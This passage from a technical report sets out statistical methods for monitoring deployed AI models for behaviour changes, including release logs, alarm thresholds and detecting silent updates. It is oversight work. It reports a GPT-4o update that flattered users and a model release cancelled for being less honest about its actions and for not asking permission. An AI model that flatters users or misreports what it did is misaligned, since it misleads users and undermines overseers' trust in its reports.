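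The same record helps if someone accidentally redeploys the faulty version. After its ten bad days, the data are about 315 million times as probable under "bad" as under "acceptable", so $p_{\text{old}}$ is almost zero and $v$ is about 5%. With $u$ at 95%, the probability that the deployed model is acceptable falls to about 10% before any new tests. If the operator logged the redeployment as an ordinary update, that probability would fall only to 80%.

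### What counts as the same version

A model name is not enough to identify a version. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, ChatGPT Work and the coding product Codex kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI distinguished the two versions by month. A monitor that pooled results by name would have averaged results from two different models.

For pooling, "version" has to mean the full configuration: the weights, system prompt, classifiers, routing, reasoning effort, tools and serving software. A developer can store a hash of the configuration (a short code that changes if any part of it changes) with each batch, and should pool batches only if their hashes match.

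Even matching hashes don't guarantee comparable results. Several other things can differ:

- **The test prompts.** If the operator replaces the prompts, old and new failure rates measure different things. Reusing the same 500 prompts for thirty days causes the opposite problem, because the 15,000 answers then give a precise rate for those prompts but say much less about others.
- **The tools.** A model with web search can behave differently after a rollback because the web has changed.
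- **The users.** This matters if the data come from real conversations. People may have changed what they ask, or learned during the fault how to get a harmful answer.

A staged rollout, where a new version first goes to a small share of traffic, also makes failures harder to detect. If 10% of requests go to a new version with a 2% failure rate and the rest go to an old one with a 1% rate, the overall rate is 1.1%, an increase that is nearly impossible to detect quickly. Separating the answers by version avoids this averaging, but only 50 of the 500 daily answers then come from the new version, so collecting as much evidence as two full batches provide would take about twenty days. The developer should send the new version a full batch of test prompts directly, whatever its share of real traffic.

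### Three changes to Claude Code

The trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, in spring 2026 is a good test of the scheme, because Anthropic published the dates of all three harmful changes and their fixes:

| Date | Log entry | Harmful changes then in force |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Effort |
| 26 March | Older reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | Effort, clearing bug |
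| 7 April | Default effort restored | Clearing bug |
| 10 April | Clearing bug fixed | None |
| 16 April | Length limits added to the system prompt | Length limits |
| 20 April | Length limits removed | None |

This is a recoverable process in Ross's sense. The product went bad, recovered for six days, went bad again for a different reason and recovered again. By 12 April, the product had changed at least once, but all three known problems were absent that day.

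The entry for 7 April shows the weakness of tracking a single acceptable-or-bad state. An operator who logged it as a rollback would have raised the probability of acceptable behaviour to 90%, even though the clearing bug lasted another three days. The configuration hash would have matched no tested version, because the old effort setting had never run with the new clearing code. The operator could also keep a separate probability for each recent change. If the restored effort setting has a 95% chance of being fine and the clearing change an 80% chance, the probability that both are fine is 76%, assuming the risks are independent.

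Test results might not have corrected the mistake. The clearing change was supposed to drop old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it drop reasoning on every later turn, which left the model forgetful and repetitive. Test prompts run in fresh sessions would never trigger the bug, yet the filter would count their good results as evidence that the update was harmless, and after two days the probability would be back at 99%. So for each log entry, the operator needs to ask whether the tests could detect the harm that change might do.

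Anthropic had trouble reproducing the bug too. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to see, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and now plans to have more staff use the exact public build. In this report's terms, some of its internal experience came from a different version and should not have been pooled with experience of the public one.

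The length limits passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. If that means success fell from 80% to 77%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 2,900 independent answers from each version. At 500 a day, that would take six days, and the limits were in place for only four. Comparing the versions question by question would require fewer answers. Anthropic found the drop by removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each.

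The lower effort setting was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic's own tests had shown that it made performance slightly worse and waits much shorter, and the company considered this a good trade until users objected. No filter would have caught this mistake, because the problem was where the company had set the limit.

### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the behaviour was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

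OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy, so a filter would have had no sycophancy results to use.

Suppose OpenAI had been running a daily sycophancy test with the same numbers as the 500-prompt example, and the update had doubled the failure rate. If OpenAI had assumed a 20% chance of harm from the update, the probability that the model was behaving acceptably would have fallen to 36% on Friday and 7% on Saturday. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. If it had assumed only a 2% chance of harm, the probability would have been 87% on Friday and 49% on Saturday. In both cases, OpenAI would have had a warning perhaps a day or two before it reached the same conclusion from user feedback and other signals. That is a modest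 gain, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The Sunday patch is a realistic example of a model moving from one bad state to another. OpenAI said the patch was meant to remove much but not all of the harm, so a monitor should have allowed for a lower failure rate. During Monday's rollback, answers came from both the patched model and the old one, so the operator would have had to record which version produced each answer.

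The rollback may not have fully restored the old behaviour. OpenAI found that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, and restoring the old model doesn't remove memories that ChatGPT saved during the faulty weekend. An operator pooling real conversations by version should therefore set $x$ below 1. This concern doesn't apply to test prompts without stored memories.

### When nobody publishes the log

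OpenAI didn't announce the sycophancy update in advance and explained little in its release notes about what had changed. This is common. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine AI companies on how well outsiders can follow changes to their models, and the average was 16.4 points out of 37. One rater scored the companies using public documents and ordinary access to the models, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

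All nine companies offered dated or numbered model versions, and eight kept a public changelog. But the changelogs mostly covered launches and prices. Only three or four companies (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in how existing versions behaved, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report.

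Model names can be misleading. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented releases over nineteen months. None of the companies with a chatbot disclosed which dated version it was running. The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't. Outsiders who want to run tests may face legal obstacles, since six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

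Better records are technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An auditor who recorded the hash could later check that the model had not changed, and could pool results by version as a developer would.

Status pages provide a few partial entries for the release log. On 27 October 2026, the first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected services but no cause. An outsider could log the date, but would have to guess whether the problem involved the model's answers and whether a later "resolved" notice meant a rollback or a new patch.

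Without better disclosure, an outsider can test for changes directly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, using the log probabilities that some services return with their answers. These show how likely each of several possible next tokens (words or parts of words) was under the model, so a single request yields far more information than the answer alone. They sent the letter "x" and asked for one token. Because the log probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, they compared averages over repeated requests.

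On five small open models altered for the test, this method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives tested. But only 23% of the model services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned log probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 services hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, none of them confirmed. Two of the providers they had asked about earlier suspected changes declined to give details, and two didn't reply. If all 37 changes were real, the rate is 0.86 changes per service per year, or a daily hazard of about 0.0024. An outsider with no release log could use that as a starting estimate of how often a service changes, but not of how often it gets worse. The rate varied by provider,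 from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI in nearly seven service-years of observation.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that needs only the text of a model's answers, so it works on services that don't return log probabilities. To take a fingerprint, the monitor sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and records the first token of each answer. It compares each fingerprint with a baseline and combines the evidence from successive fingerprints. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, the monitor records a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

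In controlled tests, the monitor detected a new model family, a new model version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a small change in the randomness setting, and it raised no false alarms. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

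### Using a detected change as a log entry

A changed fingerprint, as in the Parasail case, doesn't indicate whether the model has become more or less likely to answer badly. Log probabilities can reveal even a single step of fine-tuning, which will usually make no practical difference to safety. Chauvin and colleagues also note that their method can't distinguish a new model from a change in infrastructure.

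An outsider can still enter the detected change in the filter, with vaguer numbers than a developer would use. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the change affected the behaviour they care about, and that if it did, the new state is equally likely to be acceptable or bad. Then $u$ and $v$ are both 50%. If the probability of acceptable behaviour was 99%, it falls to 75%. If it was near zero because the model had been bad for a long time, it rises to 25%, since the provider may have fixed the fault. Two batches with five bad answers would then bring these probabilities to about 98% and 88%.

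An outside auditor can therefore use a detected change to decide when to test more, and use the test results to determine whether behaviour got better or worse. The two kinds of evidence must come from separate data. If the auditor detects a change because the count of bad answers rose, enters that change in the log, and then processes the same count, they use the evidence twice.

The hourly method compares two adjacent windows of 24 samples, so it may take up to a day to flag a change. The auditor should therefore keep the daily counts, date the entry to when the change probably happened, and rerun the filter from that point.

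The fingerprint monitor registers a rollback as a second change, because its baseline has already moved to the faulty version. To recognise a return to the earlier version, the auditor has to keep the old fingerprints and compare the new one with all of them. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study on identifying the models behind coding agents, warns that similar behaviour doesn't establish that two models have the same weights. An auditor could still pool results after a close match, but with a lower value of $x$ than a developer who has compared the configurations directly.

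A stable fingerprint is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's three changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the direct interface to its models, so a fingerprint of that interface would have shown nothing unusual during the 47 days from the first change to the last fix. The coding sessions did contain evidence of the changes. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away, with shallower reasoning. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her analysis, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found.

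## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on an alarm

After every batch, the filter gives a probability that the model is acceptable, and the operator must decide how low that probability can fall before someone acts. A threshold of 50% or 90% is easy to explain, but neither determines how often false alarms will occur.

In the 500-prompt example, with known rates of 1% and 2% and both hazards at 0.01, a rough calculation gives a false alarm about every 45 batches with a threshold of 90%, every 80 with 80%, and every 300 with 50%, as long as the model stays acceptable. With 5,000 independent prompts a day, false alarms would be rare at all three thresholds. If testing stopped, the probability would fall below 80% after 26 days, and an alarm set at 80% would go off even though no bad answers had been observed.

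In three experiments, Ross aimed for roughly one false-alarm episode in every 150 to 200 observations. A false-alarm episode is an unbroken run of alarms that begins while the process is acceptable. The resulting thresholds were 98.5% for the drifting failure rate, 48.5% for a machine that degrades and recovers, and 20.5% for the white wines.

A threshold limits the chance that an alarm is false, provided the priors are right. Halme and Koivunen prove this for the single-change model. Whenever an alarm goes off, the probability that the process is still acceptable is below the threshold, so the average of that probability over all alarms is below it too. A threshold of 80% therefore allows up to four alarms in five to be false. In the 500-prompt example, slightly more than half would be false, because false alarms come about every 80 days and real faults about every 100. But if the model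 actually breaks only once in 1,000 days, the same threshold will produce about a dozen false alarms for each real one.

### From costs to a threshold

An operator could instead derive the threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a needless rollback costs 1, in whatever unit the operator likes, and missing a bad period costs 4. If the probability that the model is acceptable is $p$, rolling back has an expected cost of $p \times 1$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times 4$. Rolling back is cheaper whenever $p$ is below

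$$\delta = \frac{4}{1+4} = 0.8 .$$

At 90%, a rollback would cost 0.9 on average and doing nothing only 0.4. At 70%, the figures are 0.7 and 1.2.

Ross gives this formula but warns that it covers only a single decision. It assumes the operator must either act now or accept the whole bad period, but a real operator can look at another batch tomorrow and then decide.

Suppose the model has a 75% probability of being acceptable. This is below the 80% threshold, so rolling back is the better choice under the formula, with an expected loss of 0.75. Instead, the operator waits a day for the next batch. A day of bad behaviour adds a loss of 0.4, and the model has a 25% chance of being bad, so waiting adds 0.1 on average. The operator then applies the 80% threshold again, which means rolling back if the batch contains seven or more bad answers. An acceptable model produces that many 24% of the time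 and a bad one 87% of the time. Needless rollbacks therefore add 0.18 on average, and failures to roll back a bad model add 0.13. The total expected loss from waiting is about 0.41, compared with 0.75 for rolling back immediately.

Waiting is better here because the next batch is informative and one day of harm is fairly minor. It might not be better with 50 prompts a day, or with a fault that could do serious damage within hours. The best policy for continuing monitoring therefore depends on how much harm each day's delay could do and on what the operator expects to learn from future data. Ross chooses the threshold to give a tolerable number of false alarms rather than trying to derive that policy.

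### Calibrating the threshold by simulation

Ross's calibration answers a practical question: if nothing goes wrong for the next 200 observations, how many times will this monitor raise an alarm anyway? The procedure is:

1. Draw a failure rate at random from the reference distribution, which represents what the operator knows about the acceptable rate.
2. Simulate 200 observations from a process that stays at that rate.
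3. Run the filter once on the simulated data and save the 200 probabilities.
4. For each candidate threshold, count how many times the probability goes from above it to below it. Each crossing starts a false-alarm episode. A sequence that starts below the threshold also counts as one.
5. Repeat many times, average the counts, and choose the threshold whose average is closest to one.

Running the filter is the slow part, but each simulated sequence needs only one run, however many thresholds the operator compares. Ross used 1,000 sequences and thresholds from 0.005 to 0.995 in steps of 0.005. Because this was a simulation study, Ross also generated a new reference sample for each sequence, whereas an operator would use the one they have. Ross chose a threshold of 0.485, which gave an average of 0.99 episodes per 200 observations.

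Drawing a new rate each time accounts for error in the reference. With 50 bad answers among 5,000 reference answers, the true rate could plausibly be 1.3% instead of 1%. At 1.3%, about 3% of days would have twelve or more bad answers, compared with 0.5% of days at 1%. A threshold chosen by simulating only the 1% rate could therefore produce far more false alarms than expected.

A weakness of counting episodes is that an alarm that comes on and never goes off counts as only one. In the wine experiment, Ross therefore considered only thresholds that gave between 0.75 and 1.25 episodes per 150 wines, then chose the one with the least total time in alarm. This precaution is sensible for any operator.

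The simulation should also resemble the real testing programme. If the test prompts come in families, the simulated prompts should too, because clustered failures produce more extreme batches. The simulation should also include harmless entries in the release log. In the previous section, logging a risky fine-tune lowered the probability from 99% to 79%, so an 80% threshold would trigger an alarm as soon as the update went live. That alarm might be a useful reminder to run more tests, but it would be a poor reason to roll back.

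### How the calibrated filter compares with a classical chart

Ross tested the calibrated filter on simulated times between machine failures. The machine failed at a rate of 10 per unit of time for the first 50 observations, 40 for the next 50, 10 again for another 50 and 50 for the last 50. The comparison method was a change-point chart, which repeatedly checks whether some point in the data so far divides it into two parts with different failure rates. After detecting a change, the chart restarts from the estimated change point. These are averages over 1,000 sequences:

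| | Bayesian filter | Change-point chart |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in detecting the first fault | 6.57 observations | 7.70 |
| Delay in detecting recovery | 4.56 | 5.55 |
| Delay in detecting the second fault | 5.66 | 6.33 |
| First faults missed | 0% | 1.2% |
| False-alarm episodes per sequence | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The filter was about one observation faster each time but had nearly 50% more false alarms, so some of its speed may come from raising alarms more readily. That can't explain all of it, because in a simpler test with one fault and no recovery, the filter was faster (6.49 observations against 8.20) and also had fewer false alarms (0.44 against 0.62).

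Ross gives two reasons why the methods aren't exactly comparable. First, the chart was set to average 200 observations before a false alarm, while the filter was set to one expected episode in 200 observations, which is a similar but not identical target. Second, the filter gives a running probability, so it detects recovery when that probability rises back above the threshold. The chart only reports changes, so Ross counted the next change it detected during the recovery period as the recovery.

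The comparison also favoured the filter because its prior for the bad failure rate was centred on 40, exactly the rate of the first fault, whereas the chart needed no such prior. The filter's advantage in detecting the first fault disappears with some less favourable priors, which the next section discusses. Both faults also raised the failure rate at least fourfold, much more than the doubling in the 500-prompt example. The results show that the filter can compete with a good classical method under favourable conditions, but they don't show how the two would compare on a language model.

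### False alarms across many behaviours

With daily testing, a monitor calibrated to give one false alarm in 200 batches produces fewer than two a year on average. If an operator tracks twenty behaviours, such as harmful compliance, needless refusals and sycophancy, and each has its own monitor calibrated this way, the expected number of false alarms is $20 \times 1/200 = 0.1$ per batch, or about three a month. Correlation between the behaviours doesn't change this average, but it makes the false alarms come in clusters.

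To get back to one in 200 batches overall, the operator would have to calibrate each monitor to one in 4,000. This costs less speed than it might seem. Halme and Koivunen give a classical result that the shortest achievable delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the average evidence per observation. For a rise from 1% to 2% with 500 prompts a day, the stricter setting adds about one and a half days to the delay. For a rise to 1.5%, it adds about five and a half. (The result is for detecting a single change when false alarms are very rare, so these are only approximate figures for a recoverable process.)

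An alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, which is easy to estimate from the filters' output. If four behaviours are in alarm, with probabilities of being acceptable of 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, the expected number of false alarms is 0.6, or 15% of the four. Halme and Koivunen report that, in the single-change setting, using the same threshold for every behaviour keeps this rate below a chosen limit, however many behaviours there are.

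That guarantee again depends on the priors. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that, without them, any monitor with a finite average time to a false alarm has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. The worst case is a system in which nothing ever goes wrong, because the monitor will still raise an alarm eventually, and every alarm it raises will be false.

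Their compromise is to let the permitted error grow with the length of monitoring. They call the ratio of error to monitoring length "error over patience". If this ratio is limited to 0.001 per batch, an operator who expects to monitor for 100 batches before reporting has a false discovery rate of at most 10%, and one who expects to monitor for 500 batches has a rate of at most 50%. The guarantee doesn't depend on a prior for when faults occur. But in their setting, a stream that has changed stays changed, so an operator would need to extend the method before using it on a model that can recover.

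### What to do when the alarm goes off

Running more tests is usually the response with the lowest expected loss. In the example above with a 75% probability, waiting a day for another 500 answers had an expected loss of 0.41, including 0.1 from harm done during that day. An operator who can run 500 prompts within the hour avoids most of that harm. The prompts have to be new, since repeating the ones that caused the alarm adds little information.

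An operator monitoring many behaviours also has to choose which to test. Halme and Koivunen describe a method that tests each stream in proportion to the current probability that it has changed. Other methods always test the streams with the highest scores for suspected change, but work better in practice if every untested stream's score rises slightly at each step, so that none goes untested for long. A recoverable filter has a similar effect automatically, because the probability that an untested behaviour is acceptable falls each day.

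More testing isn't always worth its cost. Wang and Lee studied how often to sample a process that can fail in several ways. When samples were free, sampling more often was always better. When each sample had a cost, there was a best interval between samples, which got longer as the cost rose.

The operator can pause the rollout if the new version has reached only some users. If a needless pause does 0.2 units of harm and a justified one prevents 3 of the 4 units, then by the one-period formula pausing is worthwhile when the probability of acceptable behavior is below $3/(3+0.2)$, or about 94%. A full rollback is worthwhile only below 80%. It therefore makes sense to set several thresholds, and to use the higher ones for actions that are reversible and do little harm if needless.

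Stopping a release before it starts is even less disruptive, because nobody depends on the new version yet. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a planned October release because the model had got worse at being honest about what it had done and at asking for permission before acting, though it was reportedly less lazy. Separate limits for each behaviour would lead to the same decision.

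An operator can roll back an update without understanding the fault. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's account of a fault that lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025. The cause was a new version of the software that runs the model, which Anthropic rolled back. A monitor that tests one batch a day would have collected only two or three batches in that time. Detecting a doubled failure rate takes about three batches in the 500-prompt example, so the alarm might have come just as the fault ended. An operator who wants to catch faults this short needs to test more than once a day or use the release log.

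A patch can keep the useful parts of an update, but engineers have to find the cause of the problem first. They can roll back the update to stop the harm while they prepare the patch.

Business customers who use a model through its developer's service usually can't do either. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that they instead change their prompts, revise the workflow around the model, or switch to a fallback, and then test again. It proposes "compatibility gates" that trigger a review when results in any risk category fall below a set standard, for example 95% of database tests passed and 100% of outputs in the right format.

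Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose the thresholds in their trial by intuition, and that strict ones may cause too many false alarms. For example, a model that formats 99.9% of its outputs correctly will fail the 100% standard in about 10% of tests of 100 outputs. Their trial used only 25 prompts, each run three to five times. A database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent update. With so few runs, there is no way to tell whether the cause was an update or ordinary randomness.

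After any of these actions, the operator has to decide when the incident is over. Logging a rollback can raise the predicted probability to 90% before any new results arrive, which would switch off an alarm with a threshold of 80%. The operator should therefore wait for test results before closing the incident. Anthropic did something similar after its quality problems in 2025. On 12 September it had deployed its fixes and saw no ongoing issues, but it continued monitoring and didn't mark the incident resolved until 17 September (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025).

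### Several possible causes with different costs

When an alarm follows several recent changes, the operator needs to choose which to undo. Dayanik, Goulding and Poor (2007), in *Bayesian sequential change diagnosis*, combine this choice with the decision about when to raise the alarm. Their model assigns penalties for each period of delay, for a false alarm and for naming the wrong cause. Waiting improves the diagnosis but prolongs the harm. They prove that the best rule uses the data only to calculate the current probabilities of "no change" and of each possible cause. When the operator raises the alarm, the best diagnosis is the one with the lowest expected penalty, which isn't necessarily the most probable one.

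Suppose a developer has recently changed both the system prompt and a safety classifier. The probabilities are 20% that nothing is wrong, 50% that the new prompt is faulty and 30% that the new classifier is. The loss is 1 for undoing a harmless prompt change, 2 for undoing a harmless classifier change, 3 for leaving a faulty prompt in place and 9 for leaving a faulty classifier in place.

| Action | If nothing is wrong | If the prompt is faulty | If the classifier is faulty | Expected cost |
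|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the prompt change | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Undo the classifier change | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Undo both | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |

If the developer could undo only one change, it should undo the classifier change, even though the prompt change is more likely to be at fault. Undoing both is better still. The developer can then reintroduce the changes one at a time, testing after each one, which also reveals the cause.

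Wang and Lee show that the operator should stop the process when the probability of any one cause exceeds a limit, and that this limit falls as the other causes become more likely. A 30% chance of a classifier fault might not justify a rollback on its own, but it could if there were also a 30% chance of a prompt fault. A monitor with a separate fixed threshold for each cause would not account for this combination.

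They also tested what happens when the operator gets the costs wrong. In one example with hard-to-detect faults, the operator thought two kinds of fault each cost 10 per unit of time when they really cost 20 and 30. The process then lost 27 units on average, whereas the right policy would have earned 22. Overestimating the costs was much less harmful. An operator who assumed 20 and 30 when both were really 10 still earned 46 units out of a possible 71. So an operator who is unsure how harmful a fault would be should probably lean towards the higher estimate.

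These results apply to a process that stays bad until someone stops it. They support the general approach of acting on the current probabilities, but they don't give the best policy for a service that keeps running, recovers and may break again.

### Triggers that would oblige a provider to act

All of these decisions are the operator's own. Abraham and Bucknall propose that some changes should create a legal duty. Existing rules often require disclosure or re-evaluation after a "material" or "substantial" change, but rarely define these terms by how the model behaves. They suggest replacing them with three kinds of trigger:

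| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts differ from before by more than a calibrated amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, routing, tools or the computing budget per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

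The component trigger looks the most practical because the provider knows, without statistics, when it has changed a part. It would have covered at least two of the three harmful changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 (the lower reasoning effort and the new system prompt). It would also give outside auditors much of the release log they now lack.

The other two triggers need thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open how to calibrate them. False alarms would matter more for a legal trigger than for an internal monitor. If a provider had to repeat a full evaluation after every alarm, and ran twenty monitors that each raised a false alarm on average once in 200 daily batches, it would repeat the evaluation unnecessarily about 36 times a year. A legal trigger therefore needs a much stricter threshold, or a second test on new data before the duty to re-evaluate begins.

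The capability and drift triggers respond to change, so a regulator who wants to know whether a model is acceptable now would also need an absolute limit and a rule for deciding when the provider has shown that the model has recovered.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers might optimise for the fixed tests while behaviour gets worse elsewhere. Changing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders private ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Many providers' terms also restrict testing by outsiders, so the paper recommends legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for auditing, governance or academic research. To qualify, they might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period.

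## Choosing the prior for bad behaviour and the size of the reference sample

Calibrating the alarm threshold limits false alarms, but which faults the monitor catches depends largely on the prior for bad behaviour, the range of failure rates the operator expects from a model that has gone wrong. The filter counts a batch against the model only if the rates in this prior explain the batch better than the acceptable rate does.

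The table shows how much this matters in the 500-prompt example, where the acceptable rate is 1%, if the operator assumes a single bad rate:

| Assumed bad rate | Bad answers needed to count against the model | Effect of ten bad answers on the odds of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7 | Multiplied by 4.8 |
| 2% | 8 | Multiplied by 7.1 |
| 5% | 13 | Divided by 61 |
| 10% | 20 | Divided by 19 billion |

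If an operator prepares only for a 10% failure rate, the monitor will count a doubling of the normal rate as overwhelming evidence that nothing is wrong. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the operator assumes 2% and the true rate jumps to 10%, a typical batch will contain fifty bad answers and multiply the odds of "bad" by more than 10 trillion. It is therefore safer to underestimate the size of a fault than to overestimate it.

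But the prior can also sit too close to the acceptable rate. Ross varied it in the machine-failure simulation from the previous section, where the failure rate rises from 10 to 40, recovers, and later rises to 50. Each prior had a standard deviation of 10 and its own calibrated threshold:

| Centre of the prior for bad behaviour | Alarm threshold | Delay, first fault | Delay, recovery | Delay, second fault |
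|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.5% | 9.7 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| 40 | 48.5% | 6.6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 60 | 60.5% | 6.4 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 65% | 7.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |

The classical chart took 7.7 observations to detect the first fault, so the filter loses its advantage on that fault with a prior centred on 20 or 100. The prior centred on 20 probably does badly because 14% of it lies below the acceptable rate of 10 and much of the rest is only slightly above it. Ordinary runs of bad luck then look like mild faults, so the calibration has to lower the threshold.

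The prior in Ross's defect-rate illustration has the same flaw. If a model's failure rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, that filter would probably classify the improvement as a fault after roughly ten batches. The operator can prevent this by cutting the prior off below some rate $c$ and rescaling the rest. In the Beta-Binomial calculation, this means multiplying the predictive term for a bad segment by

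$$\frac{S_c(a+y,\;b+N-y)}{S_c(a,b)},$$

where $S_c(a,b)$ is the probability that a Beta$(a,b)$ variable exceeds $c$. Setting $c$ at 1% would still leave rates such as 1.01%, which no realistic amount of testing can distinguish from the reference. A cut at perhaps 1.3% would also make recoveries quicker to confirm. The cost is that a model with a true rate of 1.2% belongs to neither state, and the filter will put it in whichever fits better.

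### How large should the reference sample be?

Ross also varied what the operator knows about the acceptable rate, which was really 10:

| Prior for the acceptable rate | Reference observations | Alarm threshold | Delay, first fault | First faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 10 | 50 | 48.5% | 6.6 | 0% |
| Centred on 15 | 50 | 47% | 7.2 | 0% |
| Very vague | 50 | 47.5% | 6.8 | 0% |
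| Centred on 15 | 5 | 3.5% | 17.2 | 0.4% |
| Very vague | 5 | 0.5% | 17.0 | 19% |

With 50 reference observations, a poor or vague prior hardly matters. With five, detection takes about 17 observations, and the vague prior also misses 11% of second faults. The delays exclude missed faults, so the last row is worse than it looks. Calibration failed in that case because even the lowest available threshold didn't reach the target of one false-alarm episode.

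Five observations give only a rough estimate of a rate. If five gaps between failures average 0.1, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 3 to 20. With fifty gaps, the range narrows to 7 to 13. The calibration simulates acceptable processes across the whole plausible range, and one with a steady rate of 20 looks very much like a fault when the reference is centred on 10. The threshold must be tiny to keep such processes from raising alarms, so detecting a real fault takes much stronger evidence.

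Each of Ross's observations is the time to one failure, so the comparable figure for an AI model is the number of bad answers in the reference, not the total number of answers. At a 1% failure rate, one day's batch of 500 answers contains about five bad ones, so a developer who uses launch day as the reference is roughly in the position of the last two rows. The reference used throughout this report, with 50 bad answers among 5,000, corresponds to the first three rows.

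The effect appears even in a single batch. With the defect-rate prior, estimating the acceptable rate from 5,000 answers lowered the multiplier for ten bad answers from 3.7 to 3.0, and estimating it from only 500 lowers it to 1.4. Most of the benefit of a larger reference sample therefore comes from the first few thousand answers.

Fifty bad answers is a reasonable minimum for the reference sample, though Ross's faults were at least fourfold increases and an operator looking for smaller ones would want more. If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand answers, collecting fifty bad ones takes about 50,000 answers. Prompts that come in families also raise the number needed, from 5,000 to 15,000 in the 1% example if the design effect is 3. A developer can run these tests in bulk before launch. If that costs too much, a well-founded prior based on earlier versions can partly replace the missing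 data, but the fourth row shows the effect of a wrong prior.

### Contaminated references and gradual faults

A reference sample may accidentally include some bad behaviour. Ross replaced an average of 5% or 10% of the reference observations with ones from a process failing at a rate of 40, and kept the original threshold. The delay in detecting the first fault rose from 6.6 observations to 6.9 with 5% replaced and 7.2 with 10%, and the filter missed no faults.

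Contamination can distort an AI developer's estimate more than this, because the developer counts bad answers instead of averaging the gaps between failures. Here, 10% contamination raised the estimated rate by only about 8%, because failures at a rate of 40 come after short gaps, which have little effect on the average gap. If 10% of the developer's reference answers came from a faulty version with a 4% failure rate and the rest from one with a 1% rate, the estimate would be 1.3%, which is 30% too high. Taking both rates as known, a batch with ten bad answers would then multiply the odds of a 2% fault by 2.3 instead of 7.1, and detection would take more than twice as long. If the developer records the configuration with every reference answer, as the release log does, it can later remove the answers that came from a faulty version.

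In another test, Ross replaced the sudden first fault with a steady rise in the failure rate from 10 to 40 over 50 observations. The filter raised the alarm on average 22.7 observations after the rise began, when the rate had more than doubled to about 24. An operator who expects gradual decline would do better with the drift model and an absolute limit.

### A change in the unexpected direction

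The filter performed worst when the prior was set for a rise in the failure rate but the rate fell. The rate dropped from 10 to 5 during both "bad" episodes, while the prior for bad behaviour remained centred on 40. The filter missed 76.9% of the first episodes and 44.4% of the second.

The likelihoods explain why. At a failure rate $\theta$, the probability density of a gap of length $y$ is $\theta e^{-\theta y}$, so the likelihood ratio of a rate of 40 to a rate of 10 is

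$$\frac{40\,e^{-40y}}{10\,e^{-10y}} = 4e^{-30y}.$$

Only gaps shorter than about 0.046 raise the odds of "bad". Gaps average 0.1 when the process is acceptable, and a gap of that length multiplies the odds by 0.2. If the rate falls to 5, gaps average 0.2, and a gap of that length multiplies the odds by 0.01, so the changed process looks even more acceptable than the unchanged one.

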